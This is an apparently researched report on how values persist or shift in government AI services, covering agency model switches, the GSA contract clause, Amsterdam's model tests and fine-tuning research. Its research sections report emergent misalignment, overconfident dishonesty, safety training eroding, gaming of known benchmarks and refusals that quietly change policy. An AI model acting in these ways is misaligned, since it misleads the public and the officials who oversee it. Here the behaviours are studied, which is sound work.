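The government dropped Claude because of limits that reflected Anthropic's values, but changing suppliers did not clearly remove those limits. OpenAI initially accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility. After a backlash from its staff and the public, it added limits on surveillance much like the ones Anthropic had wanted. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already suggested that most of the industry shared Anthropic's red lines. If the leading developers agree on a restriction, a government that switches between them may still face it.

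The change may have mattered more in everyday work, where nobody was looking for it. Models can differ in whose account they put first when summarising a cable about a protest, how much information they offer when drafting a reply to a citizen, and which requests they decline. Propel's tests on food-stamp questions found differences of this kind between developers' models. StateChat's users could have noticed a change in tone in March 2026, but they would have had trouble separating it from the effects of the older training data or their own unfamiliarity with the tool.

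No published test found so far compares the values of an agency's old and new models. Michael reported that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. This is useful information about satisfaction and speed, but users may well prefer a model because it raises fewer objections, and whether that is an improvement depends on whether the objections were justified.

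The State Department was well placed to find out how Claude's answers differed from GPT-4.1's, because StateChat could run several models. It could have removed personal details from 1,000 past requests, put them to both models, and had staff compare the answers without knowing which model wrote which. If Claude declined 10 requests and GPT-4.1 declined 30, the subjects of the extra refusals would matter more than the total, because 20 extra refusals on asylum would amount to a policy change that no official had approved, while 20 spread across every topic would be a small inconvenience.

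Such a comparison should keep the system prompt the same, at least at first, to isolate the effect of changing the model. The agency could then adjust the prompt to see which differences it can remove. Without these steps, an agency that migrated successfully would know that the chatbot still worked and people still used it, but not whether or how much its values had changed.

### Can anything lock in if models keep changing?

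The speed of these changes supports an objection to the idea of lock-in. Developers release new models every few months and withdraw old ones, so an agency could not keep the same default model for twenty years, and each replacement is a chance to choose better values. On this view, the early defaults of a government AI service, unlike the poverty line, will not last long enough to matter much.

The objection is largely right about the model itself. The State Department replaced the model behind its main chatbot in days, and Singapore has built on American and Chinese base models at different times. Federal agencies can now buy ChatGPT or Claude by the token without committing to further purchases. Even the Pentagon, which had a single supplier and unusually slow approvals, left that supplier in about seven months. Today's evidence is much too weak to support a claim that governments will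 remain stuck with one company's model for decades.

But when agencies replace a model, they usually keep the system prompt, the filters, the forms that staff fill in and the test sets. The ideal answers in those test sets could carry an old value choice into each new model, as in the GOV.UK Chat example. Agencies also want to minimise disruption, so they may favour the candidate whose answers most resemble the old model's.

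Agencies also change models less often than developers release them. NASA's 2025 inventory listed a model from 2024, and StateChat moved backwards by more than a year. A new release gives an agency a chance to reconsider its defaults, but someone still has to approve the upgrade and examine what came with it.

Testing each new model carefully can do much more to correct a value choice than changing models more often. Suppose an agency changes its model once a year, and each change brings a 1% chance that someone notices a particular value choice and corrects it for good. The choice then has a 90% chance of lasting ten years (0.99 to the tenth power). If the agency changes models twice a year, the chance is still 82%. If it changes models once a year but tests well enough to raise the chance of a correction to 10% each time, the chance falls to 35%. The 1% and 10% figures are invented, and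 real corrections do not always last.

Switching models can also undo a correction. A developer may change how readily its next model gives advice, and an agency that had adjusted the old model may then get different results from the same prompt. The service's values would drift instead of locking in, which could be just as bad for a claimant who needs consistent treatment. An agency needs the same tests to keep a good value choice as to remove a bad one.

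## US contract rules on a model's values

An agency may find through testing that its new model behaves badly, but it may have no right to demand better behavior unless its contract provides one. The US government has been working on such a contract term since 2025. It started as a ban on "woke" AI, and by October 2026 it had become a duty to make reasonable efforts at accuracy.

### From neutrality to accuracy

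On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It told agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty when evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires that models not slant answers towards "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and that developers not deliberately build partisan judgements into them. The order made an exception for judgements that users ask for or can easily see, so a speechwriter could still request a partisan speech.

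The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 that relied mostly on disclosure. Suppliers had to provide documents such as their usage policy and a summary of the model's abilities and limits, and give users a way to report bad answers. An agency could therefore learn something about a model's leanings without defining neutrality itself.

The General Services Administration (GSA) then drafted a standard clause. The March 2026 version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, repeated both principles almost word for word but left out the exception for judgements that users ask for. It also barred a model from refusing government requests because of its supplier's own policies. An agency and its supplier could renegotiate the terms on data export and model changes for a particular order, but not the neutrality principles. The law firm Burr & Forman notes in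 *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* that GSA released the draft just after the government's break with Anthropic.

GSA's second draft, published in June, was milder in most respects but stricter on neutrality, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). GSA removed the ban on refusals and the mention of DEI, but suppliers now had to "ensure" that a model was neutral, where the March draft had required only "commercial efforts". The June draft also listed ways bias could enter, from the choice of training data to the system prompt.

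| Version | Standard for the model | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Order, July 2025 | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Agencies buy only models that comply |
| Guidance, December 2025 | The same | Suppliers disclose how the model works |
| Draft, March 2026 | The same, with DEI as an example of dogma | Suppliers make commercial efforts |
| Draft, June 2026 | The same, without the example | Suppliers ensure compliance |
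| Final clause, October 2026 | Accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity | Suppliers make reasonable efforts |

GSA received more than 75 comments on its June draft over the summer. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with serious objections. The neutrality principles were one of the disputed points. Many contractors sell services built on another company's model, so they can't control how it was trained. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that such firms cannot guarantee a model's neutrality. BSA, a software trade group, also objected that most of the duties concerned things only the original developer controls.

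Civil liberties groups also wanted the principles removed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and two other groups named them as a key concern in a joint letter, according to Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*. GSA took out most of the neutrality language, and Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had warned about the dollar deals, responded "Hallelujah". She called the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually".

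A supplier could not promise neutrality because somebody has to decide which claims are false and how many extra refusals on one side are too many. Suppose an agency writes 200 pairs of requests, each pair asking for the best case for a policy and the best case against it. The model declines two requests on one side and 22 on the other, which looks like a strong bias. But if 15 of the 22 asked it to repeat a false claim, declining them followed the truth-seeking principle. Without those 15, the gap shrinks from 20 refusals to five.

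The final clause took effect on 19 October. It requires suppliers to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It drops the earlier ban on partisan judgements. It no longer lists the principles and mentions them only in requiring suppliers to provide related documents and testing methods on request. Tillipman points out that GSA could not drop the principles entirely while the 2025 order remains in force.

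A duty of accuracy does not cover every value choice in a model's answers. The two official figures on disability benefit appeals are both correct, but one could encourage a claimant to appeal and the other could discourage them. The clause would help an agency complain about a wrong figure, but not about which correct figure the model gave. The neutrality principles would not help much either, since discouraging appeals is not obviously partisan.

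### What an agency can do about a model

The rest of the clause gives agencies practical powers over the models they buy. These changed less between versions than the neutrality duty did.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | At any time, with its own benchmarks | The same, but it must reveal them if it penalises a supplier for bias | Allowed, for any factors it chooses |
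| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | The same | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs | A cap for each contract | At most 25% of the order |
| Access to old and new models together | 30 days, or 15 for a minor version | The same | The same, but weaker if another company retires the model |
| Data export | All government data, in open formats | Open or standard formats | Unclear |

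The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it decides to measure. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the clause lets it test the system as its own users see it, with the agency's settings in place. A test of the bare model would miss the effects of the system prompt and filters. Suppliers must make their best efforts to provide the tools. An agency could ask its chatbot a thousand questions about appeals and count how often the answers mention the deadline. The open-ended wording about other factors would cover such a test even though it has nothing to do with ideology.

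Suppliers must also tell the government within seven days about any material change that makes a model noticeably more biased, less truthful or less capable, or that weakens its guardrails. As Zava explains, the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and any harm the supplier found. But the seven days start when the supplier identifies the change, which may be long after users first encounter it. A supplier that tests its updates carefully will have more to report than one that barely tests them, so the government needs its own tests.

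If an agency does not like what it finds, it can suspend the model. Both drafts allowed this only until the supplier dealt with the problem, but the final version Will quotes lets the government suspend use "at any time". GSA strengthened this power while weakening the neutrality duty. Suspension alone does not correct anything. An agency can switch within days if it has a second model ready, as the State Department did for its chatbot. Otherwise, it has to withdraw the service from its users.

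Removing a model also costs money. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke it, the supplier must help pay for the removal, up to 25% of the value of the order. If the order is worth $400,000 and removal costs $250,000, the supplier pays at most $100,000 and the agency pays at least $150,000. The agency would pay more if it had built forms, training and other systems around the model, because these would raise the cost of removal but not the cap.

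The cap makes the liability almost worthless for heavily discounted products. If a contracting officer applied the clause to Gemini's $0.47 deal, and the price counted as the value of the order, Google's maximum liability would be about 12 cents. A higher cap would make agencies freer to leave, but it might deter small suppliers, and Google would have little reason to offer such a low price if it risked a large bill.

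According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a supplier's standard terms cannot cancel these powers, because the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click.

### When the model or the supplier changes

Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, read the March draft's terms on exporting data and comparing models as an attempt to prevent dependence on one vendor. The later version kept the right to compare models. Before a supplier replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to both versions for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor update. During that time the agency can ask both versions the same questions and see whether the new one is more cautious, wordier or more likely to give advice.

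The right is weaker where a contractor resells another developer's model. The contractor then has five business days to pass on the developer's notice, and must make its best efforts to provide the new model once it is available. In a current example from Zava, Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model StateChat had used, on 30 November. A reseller that used its full five days would have left an agency 54 days to prepare, which is enough only if the agency has already written its tests. OpenAI planned to close its evaluation service on 30 November too, so a team that relied on that service also had to rebuild its tests.

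It is less clear whether the final clause requires vendors to support data export. The March draft entitled agencies to export everything, including conversation histories and custom knowledge bases, in a form that another system could read and rebuild. Alston & Bird, a law firm, reports that the June draft still required open or standard formats. Neither Will's account of the final clause nor Zava's mentions an export duty, although Zava advises private buyers to insist on one. An agency that wants to be able to export its data should check its own contract rather than rely on the standard clause.

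Export matters even more because the final clause requires suppliers to delete government data permanently when a contract ends, unless the government tells them otherwise in writing. They must also delete backups and any model they fine-tuned for the agency. This protects people's privacy, but it could also destroy the kind of records that made the kidney remedy possible. If an agency finds a fault in its chatbot two years after changing suppliers and did not save the conversations, it may have no way to find the people who received bad advice.

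### A rule that GSA can withdraw

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its existing purchasing rules. The clause stays in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it a regulation through formal rulemaking, which would include another round of public comment. GSA has not given dates for this.

The form made the clause quick to adopt. GSA published it at the end of September, and contracting officers could use it immediately, before the official start date. They may also add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in the November update of its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts through which agencies buy commercial products. A future GSA could use the same methods to remove the clause.

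The effect on lock-in depends on the part of the clause. An administration could replace the wording on accuracy without persuading Congress, which it would have to do to remove the poverty line from dozens of benefit laws. But it could remove the testing rights and the 30-day comparison just as easily. It could also bring back the stricter neutrality language of June, since the order behind that language still stands.

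A formal regulation would be harder to change. That would give agencies and suppliers a reason to invest in the tests the clause allows, because the right to run them would probably last. But it would also lock in phrases such as "unsolicited ideological content" before anyone knows how officials will interpret them. Collingridge's advice to favour choices that are easy to correct would support a trial period, provided that GSA uses it to learn how the clause works. The clause is less than two months old and has not yet led to any published test results or suspensions that could settle the matter.

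Even if GSA withdraws the clause, contracts that already contain it will keep it until the parties amend them. Some of these contracts may outlast the administration that made them. GSA's current discount on Claude, which replaced the one-dollar offer, runs until January 2029, when the next president takes office.

### Correcting a model or imposing a view

An elected government has a strong claim to these powers. If officials do not decide how a public service treats its users, the unelected developer does. A government that finds its benefits chatbot steering people away from appeals should be able to test for the problem, demand an improvement and stop using the model if none comes. The transplant network used a similar power when it banned race-based kidney calculations, including at hospitals that had been satisfied with the old formula.

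But an official can use the same tests and the same threat of suspension to make a model share the administration's opinions. For example, a doctor at a federal hospital might ask a model how to estimate kidney function, and the model might give the current equation and add that the older one delayed transplants for some Black patients. One official may see this as a useful warning about old test results, while another may see it as unsolicited ideological content, a phrase the clause does not define. The two could agree that the statement is accurate and still disagree about whether the model should have volunteered it.

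Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, told Will that testing models for bias is hard to criticise, but that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". She fears that an agency could declare a subject ideological and then refuse to work with a supplier. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thinks the final version leaves less room for political misuse than the drafts did, though an official could still interpret "objectivity" broadly to pressure a supplier.

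The March draft would have gone further by requiring suppliers, when asked, to follow as far as possible any AI directive the budget office issued during the contract. Halfway through a contract, a new memo could then have changed what a model had to do, without negotiation or a vote in Congress. The same term would also have let a new administration quickly correct its predecessor's mistakes.

Narrowing the powers limits good corrections along with bad ones. If GSA allowed tests only for factual accuracy, officials could not use them to enforce an ideology, but also could not use them to check whether a chatbot discourages appeals. No wording can permit only justified corrections, since people disagree about which ones are justified. Appealing to neutrality does not settle this, because what counts as neutral is part of the disagreement.

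Rules about how officials use a power can still make abuse harder. Under the March draft, the government could keep its benchmarks secret. Pullin and colleagues report that the June draft required it to reveal them when it penalised a supplier for bias. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that suppliers would have received written notice and a chance to fix the fault before losing the contract. A supplier that can see the test questions can show that they are unfair, but it can also train its model to pass them without behaving better elsewhere. As a compromise, the government could publish the criteria and some example questions, and keep the rest private until they have been used.

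Self-censorship by suppliers may be a greater danger than formal penalties. If a supplier knows the government may test its model for undefined ideological content and suspend it without giving a reason, the supplier has an incentive to remove anything that might cause offence. The model could then become vaguer about race, climate or abortion without any official asking for it. There would be no government decision to challenge in court or reverse after an election. This is a prediction about incentives, and the softer final wording makes this outcome less likely. An agency could check by comparing the model's answers on such subjects before and after the clause took effect.

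### One buyer's terms for everyone

Federal requirements could also affect people who have nothing to do with the US government. If a supplier complies by changing a model's post-training, the change affects everyone who uses the model, unless the developer maintains a separate version for the government. Complying through an instruction in the system prompt affects only the service that uses that prompt.

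The changes most likely to spread from the federal version of a model to other customers are the ones those customers are least likely to notice. A developer can either pay to train, test and update a separate version, or give everyone the federal one and risk losing customers who dislike it. It would probably keep a separate version if the change were obvious, such as a refusal to discuss DEI, because other customers would complain. But they might not notice a slight change in which facts the model volunteers, and the developer could then give it to everyone without losing business.

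Both GSA drafts required suppliers to disclose whether they had modified or configured a system to comply with rules other than those of the US federal government. GSA evidently considered that another government's requirements might shape the models it bought, and other governments have equal reason to ask about the effect of US requirements.

There is no public evidence that any developer has changed its general model to satisfy GSA. The final wording gives developers less reason to do so, since most already want their models to be accurate and to admit uncertainty, and few customers would object to improvements in either. Large developers also sell to buyers who want different things, so a single political slant would be bad for business. Developers would be more likely to change their general models if GSA restored the June draft's duty to "ensure" neutrality, because they could not easily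 meet it with a system prompt that each agency can rewrite.

The seven-day notice goes only to the American government. Foreign public services that use the same model, such as Estonia's schools or Rwanda's clinics, would learn of a change in its behaviour only if their own contracts required notice or they tested for it themselves.

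## Tests and experiments on changing a model's values

GSA's clause lets an agency test a model and suspend it, but someone has to write the tests first. The City of Amsterdam has written some for models that answer in Dutch, and its results give an idea of how much a buyer can learn about a model's values. Researchers have retrained models to study a separate problem, which is whether a buyer can then change one value without disturbing others.

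### What Amsterdam measured

*From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) describes the city's "Grip on LLMs" project, which helps officials choose between language models. The project started with an advisory board of nine city employees, including AI project managers, policymakers, a diversity officer and a sustainability officer. Seven of them rated ten values from 1 to 5. Inclusion scored highest, followed closely by factuality, while cost averaged only 3.7. In a later discussion, members said they could accept a model that fails to answer as long as it admits its limits. The researchers therefore added honesty, which had not been on the questionnaire.

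The six items on the final list were energy use, social bias, factuality, honesty, openness about training data, and cost. The board considered political bias less urgent, so the city has not tested for it yet.

The researchers also surveyed 429 employees who used the city's internal chatbot. These users cared most about quality and factuality, and they cared much less about inclusion and sustainability than the board did. Samson and colleagues suggest that the employees may not have been aware of the wider risks. The employees may also just have had different priorities. The tests mostly followed the board's priorities, and neither group represented the city's residents. A small number of officials therefore also made a value choice when they decided what to measure.

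The team then had to turn each value into something a computer could score. There was no Dutch test of honesty, so they compiled 530 prompts that a model should not answer with confidence, for example because they contain a false premise or leave out necessary information. One prompt is a question about who the first female prime minister of the Netherlands was, although the country had not had one when the team wrote the paper. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model, failed because it named Dries van Agt, a man, before explaining that there had been no female prime minister. Three language models judged the answers, and the team checked the judging method against human ratings. A model's honesty score is the share of prompts on which it properly admitted its limits.

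The team measured social bias with two existing Dutch tests. One checks whether a model relies on stereotypes about age or disability when a question is ambiguous. The other simulates hiring decisions and compares how candidates fare by gender and country of origin. The factuality score comes from shortened versions of three English tests, which the team translated by machine.

The team tested 31 models. Six of them show the range of results:

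| Model | Factuality | Honesty | Gender gap in hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Mistral Medium 2505 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

No model did best on every measure. GPT-5 scored highest on factual knowledge but acknowledged its limits on only 14% of the honesty prompts, compared with 43% for the older GPT-4o. The paper calls this the lowest honesty score, but in its detailed results four small models scored lower. Samson and colleagues suspect that developers have been training models to seem helpful, which rewards confident answers. Mistral Small, an open-weight model, nearly matched GPT-4o on both measures at about a tenth of the cost.

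On prompts that required specialised knowledge, none of the 31 models acknowledged its limits more than 12% of the time. Questions about benefit rules often require such knowledge.

A model's score on the hiring test can depend heavily on how the prompt indicates gender. When the prompts stated a candidate's gender, Gemma 3 27B had a gap of 0.23 between men and women, the largest of any model. When only the candidate's name indicated gender, the gap was zero. The city's overview gives the average, 0.12, which matches neither result. An official who wanted to use Gemma on real applications would need to know which kind of prompt those applications more closely resemble.

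Samson and colleagues acknowledge such problems. They recommend using the overview to draw up a shortlist and say that reducing bias to a single number is theoretically problematic. Their bias scores cover four characteristics, while the city recognises sixteen grounds of discrimination, including postal code and residence status. They do not know whether a model that does well in simulated hiring would also treat people fairly in benefits processing or fraud detection. GPT-4o translated several of the tests, which may have favoured OpenAI's models, although Mistral Medium beat GPT-4o on factuality.

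The team also tested each model with its default system prompt, or none, and turned off extended reasoning where it could. Adding one sentence telling GPT-5 to say when it does not know might have raised its honesty score considerably, but the team did not try this. Developers have since released newer models, so a buyer today would have to run the tests again.

None of Amsterdam's tests would show whether a chatbot encourages or discourages appeals. A city could add a test for this quite easily once someone thought of it.

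### Where a model's stances come from

If a test reveals a stance the buyer dislikes, it helps to know which part of training produced it. Post-training often has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it is trained on pairs of answers to write more like the one that people or another model rated higher.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through both stages. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested subjects, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

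One experiment compared two popular datasets for supervised fine-tuning: WildChat, which contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers written by a model. Neither is meant to teach opinions, but 72% of the relevant WildChat examples took a neutral stance, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The models' answers shifted in the same directions. In the smallest Llama model, WildChat raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. Alpaca raised it by only one point and increased the share of supportive answers by 15. With WildChat, nearly all the change came in the first tenth of training.

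Preference optimisation then changed these stances much less, at least with two standard datasets. On most subjects, the stances from supervised fine-tuning remained. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which is a little too strong, since one method raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points.

The model's earlier stances survived largely because the later training data did not challenge them. In the standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually differ in length or tone but take much the same position. The researchers therefore built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposing answer. When they rewarded support for immigration, a common method called DPO raised supportive answers by 53 points. When they rewarded opposition, which the model had rarely expressed before, the model shifted only part of the way towards it. Another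 method, PPO, which penalises a model for departing from its earlier behaviour, hardly moved the stances in either direction.

An old "ideal answer" in a chatbot's test set could outlast a change of model for the same reason. Bhatia and colleagues mention a 2026 blog post by Engels and colleagues that reports the same pattern for safety behaviour. But the models Bhatia and colleagues used had at most 8 billion parameters. Commercial developers use much more data and more complicated training, so the balance between the two stages may differ in the models governments buy.

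### A thin layer

A public body that retrains a model may find that the correction does not last. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models behave rather like springs and tend to return to what they learned from raw text. In their theory, when new training disturbs a model, the effect on each older dataset depends on that dataset's size:

size of the dataset × loss of fit to it = roughly the same for every dataset

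Suppose a model learned from a trillion words of raw text and 100 million words of post-training examples. The raw text is 10,000 times larger, so a disturbance that reduces the model's fit to the raw text by one unit reduces its fit to the examples by 10,000 units. The model therefore loses the behavior it learned from the examples long before it loses its ability to write English.

In the first of two tests, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained each version on the others' answers. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers was easier than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, as measured by training loss (the model's error on the text it is learning). Some differences were large (0.159 against 0.202) and others tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). Loss also depends on how predictable each version's answers are, so this is fairly indirect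 evidence.

The other experiment measured behaviour. The researchers trained two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer but deteriorated faster, and ended up less safe than the others. After the initial drop, the decline slowed. The same happened when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models that had read more raw text.

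The theory depends on an assumption about how data are distributed, and Ji and colleagues lacked the resources to test it across a model's whole training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea from whole datasets to single training examples. If the theory holds for larger models, an agency that corrects a model with a few thousand examples should expect the correction to be fragile. A colleague who later retrains the model to write shorter letters could accidentally remove the correction.

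### Fifty answers about the workplace

Retraining can also change behaviour unrelated to the training examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models to write computer code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then began to give toxic answers to general questions, especially GPT-4o and a Qwen model made for coding. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear when models were trained on secure code, or on flawed code presented as educational.

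Emergent misalignment does not happen to every model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained each of 12 open-weight models twice. Two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned both times, and three others did so once. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern, since alignment fell in all four models it covers, which were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters. The problem may therefore be worst in the large models that governments are most likely to want.

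Schreiber and Goldstein also found that stopping training early often prevents misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after eight of 40 steps, before its other answers got worse. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could keep at least 90% of the new skill and avoid the misalignment. This did not work for training on reckless medical advice, which made all 12 models misaligned early on. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule and found no strong run that behaved better overall while fitting the training data equally well. Both results can be right, because a model whose training is stopped early usually has not fitted its data as closely.

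In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on small sets of examples that a business could plausibly use. Their experiments are more relevant to public services than tests with sabotaged code or dangerous medical advice, because a ministry might well train its chatbot on its own staff guidance but would not deliberately train it on harmful material. One of the training sets had 50 questions and answers about hiring, performance reviews and conflicts at work. The answers read like a human resources consultant's and tended to attribute individual problems to the structure of the organisation.

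After this training, the model's answers moved to the left on unrelated subjects such as criminal justice and the environment. The shift was about 90% as large as the shift from training on 200 openly left-leaning answers about economics. Training on 62 practical answers about business and finance with a free-market slant moved the model to the right. Even economics answers that the researchers had written to be balanced moved it somewhat to the right.

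Graham and colleagues asked open questions, such as what the model thought about a particular social group. The original GPT-4.1 never gave an extreme answer, but the version given 200 dry, academic, right-leaning economics answers did so 28% of the time. Its score on a standard mathematics test stayed within a point of the original's, so an agency that checked only whether the model still worked would have missed the change.

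The size of the shift depends on the measure. Another language model scored most of the answers, but multiple-choice questions that needed no judge showed the same pattern. On an established survey of political opinions, the model's score moved only slightly, from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. The effect was smaller in Gemma 3 12B. Mixing an equal amount of ordinary assistant data into the training roughly halved the leftward shift in GPT-4.1 and reduced the rightward shift even more.

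Together, the training experiments suggest why a model's values can be easy to disturb and hard to set precisely. Post-training changes a model only shallowly, so a few dozen examples can alter its effects. But many different kinds of people could have written the same 50 answers about the workplace, and training changes the same parameters that produce the model's answers on everything else. Often the easiest way for a model to fit the examples is to write like a certain kind of person, who also has opinions about crime and the climate. Whoever prepares the examples cannot easily control which of those other opinions the model picks up.

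### Whether values return through users

A model's values might also persist because people adopt them. Developers train new models partly on what people write and which answers they prefer. If an old model has influenced those people, a new one may learn the old model's views from them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) predict that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. They define lock-in as a belief becoming dominant and lasting, however easy or hard it would be to switch.

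They begin with a mathematical model in which many users and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each user has some evidence and also consults the AI, which has combined the beliefs of all the users. Users treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although their own opinions are already part of it, so they count those opinions twice. The group becomes confident and wrong if:

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

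Here a trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief as much weight as one's own. With 100 users, the group finds the right number when trust is 0.05 in both directions (100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25), but not when it is 0.2 (100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4). It seems that very little trust would be enough for a service with millions of users to go wrong, though Qiu and colleagues point out that people give each person's belief less weight as a group grows.

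If the formula is right, a public service can break its own part of the loop. Anthropic does not see the questions people ask GOV.UK Chat, so its models cannot learn from them. The AI's trust in those users is therefore zero in the formula, which makes the product zero however much they trust the chatbot. A slower loop could still run through the staff, for example if they rewrote their ideal answers to match the replies users liked best.

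The formula also concerns factual questions, which a group can get wrong. Whether a chatbot should encourage appeals has no correct numerical answer, so the danger there is that people stop disagreeing.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Each copy held an opinion taken from an online debating forum, and another copy played an expert who summarised everyone's views and reported back. After 200 rounds, opinions on all four topics, including population decline, had gathered near one end of the scale. But the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the expert and gave them no new outside evidence. Copies of one model may also agree with each other more readily than people do.

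To get evidence from real people, the researchers used WildChat, the same collection of conversations that Bhatia and colleagues used for training. It covers about 838,000 conversations with 167,000 users over a year. The researchers measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. If the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and fall faster after the release of a version trained on newer human data.

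Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three updates the researchers could study. They also examined the most active 1% of users individually, to rule out new users as the cause. All six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

Three dates is a small sample, and other changes around the same time could have affected the trend. The researchers did not know what the new versions had learned from users, so they inferred the loop from the timing. A new version may also be better at certain tasks and attract more messages about them. People who ask a chatbot about fewer subjects have not necessarily narrowed their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, write that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops", and recommend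 randomised experiments.

Experiments published in 2026 have tested half of the loop, the influence of chatbots on people, but their results differ on how long that influence lasts. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 American adults considered real dilemmas that set personal values against social ones. Talking to a language model temporarily shifted their priorities towards personal values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations caused persistent changes in people's moral judgements. The chatbot in the second study was trying to persuade people, which may explain the difference. A benefits chatbot that explains deadlines is more like the one in the first study.

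The other half of the loop, in which values return to new models through users, still rests mostly on theory. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates an assistant that earns trust by closely matching its user's values. The user then relies on it more, and its influence grows. None of these 2026 studies tracked whether people's altered opinions carried over into the training of a new model, so the evidence for this half remains weak.

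### Instructions, retraining or the developer

A public body that wants a different default can write new instructions, retrain the model or ask the developer for a change. Graham and colleagues compared instructions with retraining most directly. They put five of their economics examples in the system prompt of the original GPT-4.1 and compared it with the version they had retrained on the full set. The prompt produced most of the same shift on new economics questions, but generally much less on other subjects. Instructions may therefore work nearly as well as retraining on the subject an agency wants to change, with less effect on other subjects.

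An agency can also use such a prompt to inexpensively preview the effects of retraining. If five examples about the workplace shift the model's answers on policing, retraining on the full set will probably shift them further. A preview that shows no shift is less informative, because retraining sometimes changed answers on subjects that the prompt had not affected.

When Graham and colleagues instructed a model to take on a role, such as an economist who emphasises market efficiency, its tone changed strongly but its underlying views changed less consistently. A chatbot told to be "a caring welfare adviser" might likewise sound kinder but still not mention appeals. Naming the desired content in the instruction is probably safer. When Arunkumar asked for every rule behind a refusal, the explanations improved greatly. Examples in a prompt can also do harm. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work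 by Afonin and colleagues in which examples of bad medical or security advice, without any retraining, led to broad misbehaviour in 2% to 17% of cases.

| Change a public body might want | Where to start | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the deadline and the risk to an existing award | Instructions | Somebody has to notice the omission |
| Admit ignorance more often | Instructions | The effect needs testing |
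| Better answers in a minority language | Retraining, or a different model | It takes a lot of text and skilled staff |
| Fewer built-in refusals | The developer, or retraining if the model is open-weight | Other safeguards may weaken |

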